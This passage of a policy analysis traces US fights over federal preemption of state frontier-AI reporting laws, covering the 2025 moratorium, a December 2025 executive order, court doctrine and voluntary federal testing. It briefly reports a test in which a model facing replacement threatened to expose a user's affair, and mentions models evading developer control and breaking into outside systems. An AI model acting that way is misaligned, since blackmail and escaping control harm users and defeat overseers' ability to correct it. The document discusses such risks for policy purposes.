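On Sunday, June 29, Cruz reached a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect state laws on children's online safety and on performers' voices and likenesses. The deal shortened the pause to five years and exempted those laws, but only if they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. In a commentary that evening, Arnold and Bullock (2025) pointed out that Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects singers from AI imitations, would likely fail this test because nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies.

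SB 53 and the RAISE Act would have had even less chance of surviving, since they apply only to AI developers. The compromise also made no exception for catastrophic risk.

Blackburn dropped the deal the next day. She said it could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", according to MeriTalk, and joined Cantwell in proposing to strike the whole provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it, Daily Caller News Foundation reported, and Cruz voted to remove his own proposal. Trump signed the package without it on July 4.

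The lopsided vote exaggerates how much senators opposed preemption. The deal had already collapsed, so supporters gained nothing by voting for the moratorium. In a later report, the Center for American Progress attributes the defeat to how drafters had reworked the moratorium to fit the budget rules, and denies that almost all senators oppose a ban on state AI laws.

The moratorium faced broad opposition, including from Republican governors and the House Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-line conservatives (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). An opponents' document on Law360 cites a letter from 260 state lawmakers. Axios (2025) reported that Republican senators objected because they valued their states' AI laws and worried about their broadband grants. After the vote, Senator Cantwell talked about robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars.

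These concerns had little to do with frontier models. If Brookman was right about SB 1047, the fight began partly over catastrophic risk, but concerns about country singers, children and broadband decided it. The states kept their power to ask frontier developers for information mostly because the ban also covered many other things that a narrower preemption clause would leave out.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act under the moratorium

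Neither New York's RAISE Act nor California's SB 53 was in force when the Senate voted. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until December. SB 53 was still in committee. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) describes both bills as they stood that July. Both were stronger in places than the laws that followed. The RAISE Act would have barred developers from deploying a model in New York if it posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. SB 53 would have required companies to publish risk assessments of models they used only internally, and no major developer was publishing these at the time.

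If the House text had become law with the rest of the package, neither state could have enforced its main duties until July 2035. The ban on dangerous releases was plainly a restriction on AI models. The duties to report incidents and to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports would almost certainly have counted as regulation too. Both states chose civil fines, so the exemption for criminal penalties would not have helped unless legislators rewrote the bills. They might not have passed the bills at all; Cantwell thought states were unlikely to adopt laws they could not enforce.

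SB 53's whistleblower protections would have had a better chance of surviving the moratorium. California could have argued that they regulate employment rather than AI models. But employees would have had fewer violations to report if the state could not enforce the rest of the act.

The public would have lost less information than state officials would have. Phillips-Robins and Singer note that leading developers already published safety policies and model cards voluntarily, though unevenly. Companies would presumably have continued some of that. They had no similar practice of sending state agencies reports on accidents or internal use.

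No federal reporting duty would have replaced them. Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110 in January, and the Commerce Department had never finalized its quarterly reporting rule. Section 43201 gave the department $500 million to modernize its computer systems, partly by buying commercial AI, but no power to question the companies that made it. The federal government would have relied on its voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and on whatever developers chose to publish.

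Frazier and Thierer argue that the moratorium would not have left a legal vacuum, because general laws on fraud, product defects, civil rights and data breaches would have stayed in force. That is a fair answer for many consumer harms, but most of those laws apply after someone has been hurt, so they do little for frontier reporting. Data breach laws require notice when personal information leaks, which does not include model weights. They also suggest that states write technology-neutral rules, but it is hard to say what non-AI product performs "comparable functions" to a frontier model.

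### The argument over a patchwork

Supporters mainly argued that state laws would form a patchwork. Frazier and Thierer counted more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025, most of them in the states. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025) argued that a company selling AI nationwide cannot pick the friendliest state and must meet the strictest requirements from all the states at once, even when those requirements have no logical relation to each other. Manufacturers and retailers made similar appeals, as did Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, who had signed one of the first broad state AI laws but wanted a pause of several years while Congress wrote a national law.

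The worry was reasonable in mid-2025, even for frontier laws. In Phillips-Robins and Singer's comparison, California's bill covered developers based on the computation they used in training, while New York's and Michigan's used spending on that computation. The California and New York bills set different deadlines for reporting incidents, and Michigan's required yearly audits but no incident reports. Only New York's bill restricted releases. The enacted laws later converged on one template, but nobody could have counted on that when Congress was debating the moratorium.

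However, companies can comply with different reporting rules much more easily than with different product rules, because sending a second report is much easier than training a second frontier model. Frazier and Thierer warned that reporting and audit costs would add up for small laboratories and startups. But New York's bill applied only to developers that had spent at least $100 million on training, and those developers can afford to file a report.

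Lutnick called the moratorium necessary "to stay ahead of our adversaries", which in AI policy mostly means China. That argument has some force against a law that could delay a release, as New York's original bill could, but it is weak against reporting requirements. The Commerce Department estimated that even its quarterly reporting rule would have taken companies little time, and so small a burden would not decide any plausible race with China.

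Supporters had a strong constitutional argument, since Congress may remove state obstacles to interstate commerce. Frazier and Thierer cite 1990s laws that stopped states from blocking telecommunications services or imposing certain internet taxes, without substituting new federal rules. The Center for American Progress replies that the tax law covered one well-defined activity, whereas the moratorium would have affected employment, health care, housing and elections. The comparison is also weak for reporting laws, because a state can learn how the internet works without taxing internet access, but can learn what an unreleased model can do only if the developer tells it.

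Opponents also objected to the moratorium's length. The Center for American Progress points out that large language models did not exist ten years earlier. The Center adds that the technology industry had helped create the patchwork it complained about by opposing federal privacy bills that would have overridden many state laws.

### Amodei's alternative

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for a federal standard instead of the moratorium in a *New York Times* essay on June 5, 2025. He began with a test in which the company's newest model, facing replacement, threatened to reveal a user's affair. He called a ten-year ban "far too blunt an instrument" for a technology that might transform the world within two years. He warned that a moratorium without a federal plan would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy.

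Amodei wanted Congress and the White House to require frontier developers to adopt and publish policies for testing their models for serious risks, and to disclose before release what they had done to make each model safe. Anthropic already did this, and he said OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar practices. A law would keep companies from abandoning them as competition grew. He was willing to accept preemption in return. States could pass narrow transparency laws in the meantime, and a federal standard could later supersede them.

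The following month Anthropic published a fuller version for legislators, which would apply only to the largest developers. CSIS compared nine frameworks, found this one among the least demanding, and was surprised that it didn't require developers to protect model weights.

The proposal suited Anthropic, since it would have bound competitors to practices the company already followed. It would also have improved on the moratorium by making publication compulsory. But public disclosure before release gives a government little information about a model that a company keeps for itself. If Congress had adopted Amodei's standard in 2025 and used it to displace all state reporting, officials might never have received the confidential incident reports and internal-use summaries that SB 53 now requires.

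### The defense bill

Republican leaders tried again that autumn to pass preemption, this time through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Center for American Progress reported that by November 17, 2025, House leaders were considering adding preemption to the bill. Trump endorsed the effort the next day, arguing that state overregulation threatened an AI investment boom.

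Using the defense bill freed the moratorium's supporters from the Byrd rule, but they now needed 60 votes in the Senate instead of a simple majority, which meant winning over some Democrats. They had no agreed federal standard to offer in exchange, and Republicans were still divided. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida opposed the attempt, and 36 state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against it.

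On December 2, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded that the defense bill was not the best place for preemption and said Republicans would look for another. The final bill did not include preemption. Trump had already issued an executive order against state AI laws when he signed the bill on December 18.

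## The December 2025 executive order against state AI laws

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, nine days after House leaders gave up on putting preemption in the defense bill. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), argues that state AI laws form a patchwork, push ideological bias into models and reach beyond state borders. It calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

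A president can't void state laws by executive order, so most of this one assigns work to federal agencies. The Justice Department must sue states, and the Commerce Department must list objectionable laws and withhold money. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must look for ways to preempt state law under statutes they already enforce. Two White House advisers also had to draft recommendations for Congress, and they published them in March 2026.

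### The Commerce Department's list

Section 4 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to publish an evaluation of state AI laws. The evaluation had to identify "onerous" laws and those the Justice Department should consider challenging. At a minimum, it had to cover laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force developers to "disclose or report information" in a way that violates the Constitution. The second category could include any frontier reporting law, if one accepts the constitutional argument.

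The list would not have voided any law, but under the order, a state with a listed law would become ineligible for some broadband money, and the FCC's deadline is counted from the list's publication.

A draft of the order that leaked in November 2025 criticized SB 53 by name, alongside Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, and dismissed the "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose catastrophic risks. The signed order names only Colorado's law. Bullock thought this change lowered the chance that the administration would target SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable".

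The Commerce Department missed its March 11, 2026 deadline to publish a list of onerous state AI laws. It still had not published the list in late April, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026), and does not appear to have done so since. If it has not, the federal government has not formally labeled SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 onerous.

### The Justice Department's task force

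The Justice Department set up its AI Litigation Task Force by internal memo on January 9, 2026, according to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force*. The task force's only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. If it wins, a judge can declare a law invalid and bar the state from enforcing it. The executive order suggests arguing that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it, and it allows any other ground the attorney general finds.

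The commerce argument relies on the "dormant" Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have inferred that states may not burden that commerce too heavily even where Congress has passed no law. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued in September 2025 that some state AI laws do so. Supporters of this argument rely mainly on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona requirement to pack Arizona cantaloupes in the state. Under *Pike*, courts can strike down a law that treats all companies alike if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

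That argument has looked weak since *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though farmers elsewhere raise nearly all the pork that Californians eat. Bullock reads the decision as generally protecting state laws that do not deliberately favor in-state businesses. SB 53 does not favor them, since many of the companies it burdens are Californian. *Pike* also treated safety laws differently, as an area where courts have long accepted local regulation. To win, the Justice Department would have to persuade a judge that the burden of filing reports clearly outweighs any benefit they have in preventing mass casualties.

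The other ground requires a federal regulation that conflicts with the state law, and hardly any federal regulations cover frontier AI. When Trump revoked Biden's reporting order, he removed a possible basis for arguing that the federal government was already dealing with the subject. Bullock adds that any company facing serious costs from a preempted law could have sued on its own, but when he wrote in December 2025, he knew of no such suit against the most prominent state laws.

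Colorado was the task force's first known target. On April 9, 2026, xAI sued to block the state's law, which aims to prevent AI systems from discriminating in areas such as employment. The Justice Department asked to join two weeks later, and the court agreed, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes the intervention as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order.

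The department argued that Colorado's law violates the Equal Protection Clause by requiring developers to "discriminate based on race, sex, religion" and other characteristics, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026). It used neither of the grounds that the order names. The equal protection argument has no obvious use against SB 53, because a duty to report an accident doesn't treat anyone differently by race or sex.

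Even so, the suit led Colorado's attorney general to agree not to enforce the law against xAI until the court decides whether to block it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The state has since revised the law.

The order does not require Commerce to refer a state law to the task force before the order can affect that law, although Baker Botts says it does. The Justice Department entered the Colorado case without a published list from Commerce, and it could sue California now on the same basis. But there is no sign of a federal suit over California's SB 53, and the New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until 2027.

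### Conditions on federal money

Section 5 uses the threat of losing federal funding to pressure states into giving up their AI laws. Like the Senate's version of the moratorium, it relies on the BEAD broadband program. States had planned to spend part of their BEAD allocations on things other than building networks, but the Commerce Department withdrew its approval for those uses in June 2025. This "non-deployment" money comes to roughly $21 billion. The order directs Commerce to declare states with listed AI laws ineligible for this money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

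The order's threat to state funding is broader than the moratorium's. The Senate's final drafts put funding at risk only for states that accepted new money, while the order puts at risk money that Congress had already provided for the states.

The main legal weakness of the BEAD funding condition is that Congress set a formula for distributing the funds and did not tell Commerce to withhold them over unrelated policies. To connect the two, the order asserts that fragmented AI regulation threatens broadband projects. Bullock finds this "a hard argument to take seriously", since a transparency rule for AI companies does not prevent anyone from building broadband networks.

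States have won a similar case. In November 2025, a federal court in Rhode Island rejected Transportation Department grant conditions that required cooperation with immigration enforcement. It held that the conditions exceeded the department's authority, were arbitrary, and violated the constitutional limits on federal spending conditions. A BEAD case would be harder because the broadband statute exempts Commerce's decisions from the usual law on arbitrary agency action, and plaintiffs suing under the statute can win only by showing something like fraud or misconduct. States would have to persuade a court that their claims fall outside those limits. Even a state that expected to win might not want to wait years for its money.

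So far the department has mostly delayed. In March 2026 it postponed its guidance on which states might be ineligible, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). In September it announced that some of the $21 billion would go to connecting homes and businesses that the program had missed. Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) quotes an outside estimate that this could cost $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion, which would leave much less money to threaten states with. The department will issue guidance on other uses once it knows the cost, and the process it set out could take 277 days, until June 2027. Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026) reports that senators from both parties were still asking for that guidance at the end of September.

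California got into a dispute over federal broadband funding that fall, but it apparently didn't concern AI. *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) describes advocacy groups urging the state to refuse $1.4 billion because they feared that federal conditions would preempt its regulations. The state took the money but insisted on enforcing its net neutrality rules and its "carrier of last resort" rules, which require phone companies to serve everyone in their territory (Neenan, 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*).

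The order's other funding provision could matter more in the long run. It directs every agency to consider making discretionary grants conditional on a state's AI laws. A state that already has an AI law could qualify by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it while receiving the grant. The state would keep its reporting law but couldn't punish a developer for ignoring it during that time. The federal government gives state and local governments about a trillion dollars a year, more than a quarter of it discretionary. The provision has no deadline, and no agency appears to have threatened a particular grant over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315.

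### A federal reporting standard from the FCC

Section 6 bears most directly on frontier reporting. It directs the FCC's chairman to open a proceeding on whether to create a federal standard for what AI developers must report and disclose, one that "preempts conflicting State laws". The FCC must begin within 90 days of the Commerce Department's list, but there is no list, so the deadline has not started to run.

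The FCC would need authority from Congress to preempt state AI laws. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, had already argued that section 253 of the Communications Act could provide it, according to Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025). That section bars state laws that prevent companies from providing telecommunications services. Carr also cited section 332, which covers mobile services.

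An AI model is not a telecommunications service, and California's incident reporting requirement does not stop anyone from providing one. Public Knowledge's *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* argues that the FCC can't even rely on its "ancillary" jurisdiction, the power to regulate matters closely connected to its main responsibilities. Bullock notes that Lawrence Spiwak, who supports preemption, calls the FCC route "a Quixotic exercise in futility". Courts have also become less willing to let agencies find large new powers in old statutes.

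The FCC itself seems to have been unsure of its authority. In a separate inquiry into state rules that might limit communications companies' use of AI, it asked the public to "provide legal theories" for its authority to preempt those rules, according to the legal blog Regulatory Oversight. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and INCOMPAS, a telecommunications trade group, supported the inquiry, as Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* reports. Twenty-three state attorneys general opposed it. They listed state laws on deepfakes, scams and rents set by AI, and argued that none was "remotely related" to limiting telecommunications networks, according to Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down*.

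If the FCC adopted a standard and courts let it stand, what officials learned would depend almost entirely on its details. The order does not specify which developers would report, at what stage, or whether anyone would check the reports. A strong standard could fill gaps in SB 53, such as stolen weights and near misses. But the administration wants a "minimally burdensome" framework, so the more likely result seems to be a public disclosure form close to what leading developers already publish. The FCC would then know little that the public didn't, while California could lose its confidential incident reports and internal-use summaries.

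How much California lost would depend on how "conflicting" was interpreted. On a narrow reading, the state duties would survive, because a developer can file with both governments. The FCC would probably read the word more broadly and argue that any extra state requirement obstructs a uniform national standard. If a court later struck down the FCC's rule, state law would apply again, but officials would have gone without reports in the meantime. If the federal standard were strict enough, Cal OES could also choose to accept compliance with it in place of state incident reporting, as SB 53 allows, and keep receiving the summaries.

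### The FTC and "truthful outputs"

Section 7 directs the FTC to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs. The commission published a proposal in July 2026, about four months late, and took comments until July 31. It does not appear to have adopted a final version.

Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains the theory. AI companies lead customers to expect that their systems will try to answer accurately. A company that secretly steers the answers toward some other goal, such as an ideological one, may be deceiving its customers, even if it does so to comply with state law. A state law that requires the deception would therefore conflict with federal law. The FTC's announcement applies this reasoning to Colorado's law, which it describes as "impliedly preempted" to the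 extent of any conflict.

But a company can comply with a state's law and tell its customers what it changed. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, objected in its comments that obeying state AI laws does not violate the FTC Act. Before the proposal, TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy think tank, pointed out that earlier FTC policy statements summarized decided cases, whereas there appears to be no court or commission ruling on the merits for AI. A policy statement generally can't preempt state law by itself, though a company could cite it in court.

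The theory hardly matters for frontier reporting, because SB 53 does not regulate what models output. A developer may train a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon because its safety framework calls for that, but a refusal is not a false answer, and the framework is public. The law firm Arnold & Porter thinks state transparency and risk-management laws can arguably coexist with the FTC's policy.

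### Whether the order discouraged states

A year after Trump signed it, the order had not changed any frontier developer's legal duties. It could still have had an effect by discouraging state legislators. Bullock considered the funding threat the provision most likely to affect state legislation, even without a legal ruling. He expected the threat to work mainly in Republican-led states, which have less political reason to fight the administration. Wealthier Democratic states such as California and New York can better afford to lose the money.

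New York's governor signed the RAISE Act soon after the order, but this is weak evidence of defiance because the legislature had already passed the bill. The order may have contributed to the milder text that later replaced the act's original text, though OpenAI and others had their own reasons to want one template for all states.

Illinois provides a better test. Its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, seven months after the order, and the law goes further than California's by requiring yearly audits. The order evidently did not scare legislators there into passing a weaker law. California has not avoided confronting developers either. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announces a November lawsuit accusing OpenAI of testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

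*Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) found in June that states were increasingly regulating AI. State legislators had moved from sweeping bills to narrower ones, but mainly because governors had vetoed or otherwise derailed the earlier bills as too burdensome. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) reports that in December the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include large technology companies, also described state AI regulation as expanding.

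The order may still have had a chilling effect in Republican-led states. Axios reported that the White House was calling legislators in those states to get AI bills it disliked changed. The three states with frontier reporting laws all have Democratic governors, which is consistent with Bullock's prediction. But no Republican-led state had such a law before the order either, so it is hard to know what would have passed without the pressure. The White House could also have made those calls without an executive order.

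### Compelled disclosure and the First Amendment

The order's most serious challenge to reporting laws is its suggestion that some of them violate the First Amendment. The amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it, and it protects companies as well as people. But governments routinely require companies to report accidents, emissions and finances, so the dispute is over which requirements go too far.

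States would first cite *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Ohio required lawyers who advertised "no win, no fee" services to mention that losing clients might still owe costs, and the Supreme Court upheld the rule. Under *Zauderer*, a state can generally make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. In *American Meat Institute v. USDA* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington applied this lenient test to a disclosure rule with a purpose other than preventing deception, and upheld country-of-origin labels on meat.

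Two other cases help states defend laws that require reports to officials. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of the money they had previously raised went to charities. But it said the state could generally publish the financial forms it required fundraisers to file. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected an investment manager's First Amendment objection to reporting its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

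Developers would respond by citing *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California required licensed pregnancy centers that opposed abortion to post a notice about state-funded services, including abortion. The Supreme Court held that the requirement was probably unconstitutional and refused to apply *Zauderer*, partly because abortion is a controversial topic. The Court said it was not questioning ordinary health and safety warnings or factual disclosures about commercial products.

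Two 2024 decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, pose a greater threat to SB 53. *NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned a law that required online businesses to write reports on whether their services might expose children to harmful content and give those reports to the state on request. The court held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it forced companies to express opinions about speech. California pointed out that the reports were confidential, but the court thought the First Amendment still applied. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court ruled against a requirement that social media companies report to the state on how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

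These cases probably lead to different results for different duties under SB 53. Incident reports look safest because a developer has to give a date and a short description of an event, much as an airline or chemical plant would after an accident. The basic parts of a transparency report, such as a model's release date and intended uses, also fit comfortably under *Zauderer*.

Risk assessments are more vulnerable to challenge because whether a model creates a material risk of catastrophe is partly a matter of judgment, and some developers consider the idea speculative. A challenger would argue that SB 53 makes developers discuss that risk on the state's terms, as the law in *NetChoice* made companies discuss harm to children. The confidentiality of the internal-use summaries would not settle the question.

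California has a good answer, though. The Ninth Circuit cases were about companies' opinions on what people may read or post. SB 53 is mostly about what a product might do, such as carrying out a cyberattack or escaping its developer's control, and it lets the company conclude that the risk is negligible. The part on weapons is harder to separate from speech because the danger there is what a model tells its user. If a court applied its strictest test, preventing mass deaths would easily count as an important enough goal, but California would still have to show that no less restrictive law could achieve it.

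This argument is awkward for an administration that also wants a federal standard. The First Amendment limits Congress and the FCC as well as California, so if it bars states from making developers assess catastrophic risk, a federal law can't require it either. Arnold & Porter expects companies to raise compelled-speech objections to the FTC's own policy, which encourages them to describe their models' objectives to users.

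### If a court struck down SB 53

If a developer won a case against SB 53, the ruling might protect only that developer. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges generally can't block a policy for people who are not part of the case. A suit by the Justice Department could produce a broader order, because the government could argue that it gets full relief only if California stops enforcing the law entirely.

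A court could also block only the act's risk assessments and leave the incident reports and whistleblower protections in force. Officials would then still hear about some disasters, but they would lose their only regular notice of the risks from internal use, the information they are least likely to get elsewhere.

A Ninth Circuit decision would not bind courts in New York or Illinois, so both states would keep their laws and would still receive internal-use summaries once those laws took effect. But the three laws use nearly the same words, so a Supreme Court ruling against one would probably invalidate the matching parts of the others.

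A court that strikes down a reporting duty can't write a replacement. If all three laws fell and Congress did nothing, no official would have a dedicated legal right to hear from a developer about an accident or a dangerous unreleased model. Officials would have to rely on leaks, lawsuits and whatever developers chose to publish or share.

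## What Washington learns through voluntary agreements

If a court or Congress set aside the state laws and put nothing in their place, federal officials would still learn something about frontier models. CAISI would keep testing models under its agreements with five companies. A June 2026 executive order invites developers to give the government early access to models that are unusually good at hacking. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, six companies have promised to have outsiders audit their safety controls. But no law requires developers to take part in any of this.

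Federal officials have a few other sources of information. In an investigation, such as the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into the AI agent incidents of 2026, they can force a company to hand over documents, but they need a reason to open one. Agencies can write disclosure terms into contracts for AI products, and Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models, but neither source gives American officials a general view of frontier development.

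### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and MeriTalk reports that it has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. On May 5, 2026, it announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI evaluates models before release, assesses some again afterward, and does joint research with the companies. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. The tests focus on abilities and risks that matter for national security.

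Developers frequently give CAISI versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see what the model could do for someone who got around them. The version on sale will usually refuse to help with a cyberattack, and a refusal shows only that the safeguard works. Evaluators from other agencies can take part through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

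No state gets information like this. Cal OES cannot test models, so CAISI provides a better check on what developers report than SB 53 does, at least for the models CAISI receives.

The voluntary arrangement does worse on most other points. NIST's announcement gives the total number of evaluations but no list of models, no results and no commitment to publish results. It also doesn't specify when a developer must hand over a model or how long CAISI gets to test it. If the testers find something alarming, they can apparently only advise the developer, since NIST describes the resulting product changes as voluntary.

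The announcement gives no terms for leaving an agreement either. But no statute lets CAISI demand a model, so a company that wanted to withdraw could presumably stop sending models. It could also stay in the program and send only the models it was comfortable showing.

### Mythos and the idea of federal licensing

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos, the model that could find and exploit software flaws, to trusted partners under Project Glasswing. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes how Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with financial executives, while federal agencies scrambled for access. OpenAI soon previewed a model with similar abilities, GPT-5.5 Cyber, to selected companies and agencies.

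By then, Anthropic's testing agreement with the government was more than a year and a half old. The scramble for Mythos suggests that the agreement had not given the rest of the government what it needed. But many agencies probably wanted to use the model to find holes in their own networks rather than to learn what it can do.

For a few weeks the administration seemed open to compulsory vetting. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the one the Food and Drug Administration uses for new medicines. Officials also appeared to be considering requiring companies to share models with the government before general release. Either idea would have given federal officials more access than any state law gives state officials, because they could have examined powerful models before release even if the developer objected.

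Neither idea made it into an order. Technology companies and other White House officials objected, and the administration reportedly dropped mandatory reviews, according to Roll Call (2026). The text ready for Trump to sign in May made vetting voluntary.

### The order Trump called off

The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony on May 21, but canceled it about three hours beforehand, when some of them were already on their way to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning. Sacks relayed a worry from parts of the industry that a voluntary review could become a licensing system, slow American developers and give China the lead. *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) also reports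 that some technology executives had objected, and that Trump had not really wanted to regulate AI.

The draft let developers choose to give the government access to their most capable models up to 90 days before release, and it expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Frazier and Rozenshtein still take some of the objections seriously. A company that took part would ship later than one that didn't. CAISI might not have had enough staff to keep up. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed to a recent three-month period in which developers released six models. If officials use a secret benchmark to help choose who gets early access, they can favor some companies over others.

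They still thought the order was worth its drawbacks, even though Frazier had supported the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. They mainly argue that dropping the order didn't keep the government out of frontier AI. Officials would still get access through back channels, on terms they worked out case by case. Dean Ball, another former White House adviser, calls this arrangement "opaque and essentially lawless".

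Days before the cancelled ceremony, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had also pressed him from the other direction, urging him to make testing mandatory.

### Early access under the June order

Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. CSIS compared it with the leaked draft and found one notable change, a cut in the early-access period from 90 days to 30. Trump said the earlier version "could've been a blocker" to American AI development, according to the Hoover Institution.

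The order, which is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up the system. It works roughly as follows:

- The agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency responsible for electronic spying and for protecting government secrets, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
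- A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts.
- If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government can then choose together which partners get the model early, so that they can fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

The government could get access to a model more than 30 days before the public does, because the 30 days are counted back from its release to trusted partners, which can come well before public release. With a restricted release like that of Mythos, the government would get access before any outside company. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer could offer only two days. If the developer never plans to release the model to anyone, there is no release date to count back from.

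The order also covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen, or that tended to evade its developer's control, would not count as a covered frontier model unless it was also good at hacking. The state laws cover all of these dangers. CAISI might catch some of what the order misses, since its agreements cover national security risks in general.

Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the NSA must run its benchmarking process whether or not developers take part. But without a developer's help, the agency would presumably have to wait for a model's release and test the version customers get, with its safeguards on.

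Observers disagree about how much the order changed. CSIS doubts that it will change how developers deal with the government in practice, because most major developers already had agreements with CAISI. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) thinks the order builds "significant institutional architecture", though voluntary in form. It also calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing before release, which overstates its novelty, because CAISI had announced its latest agreements four weeks earlier. But the order did give the job to agencies with far more money and classified knowledge than a standards agency has.

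### A framework that the public cannot read

The agencies finished the detailed framework for early access around the August 1 deadline, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director discussed the program in public but did not name the participating companies. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency wants access to "all" models.

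The framework was still secret on September 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Publishing the NSA's benchmarks could show attackers which techniques work and show developers how to score just under the threshold. It is harder to see why the list of participating companies, which would not help attackers, or the basic rules for taking part should be secret.

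The secrecy also makes the program hard to compare with state law. The framework may call for more information from developers than the order does, perhaps including information about accidents or internal use, but outsiders can't rely on that. A member of Congress deciding whether to displace SB 53 would need to know what the framework covers.

### The White House Accord

Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord on September 29, 2026, after several of the companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign. Meta and Nvidia signed, though they were not among the five companies that had CAISI agreements in May.

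The text is short. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarizes it, each company should set up four layers of controls:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
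- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

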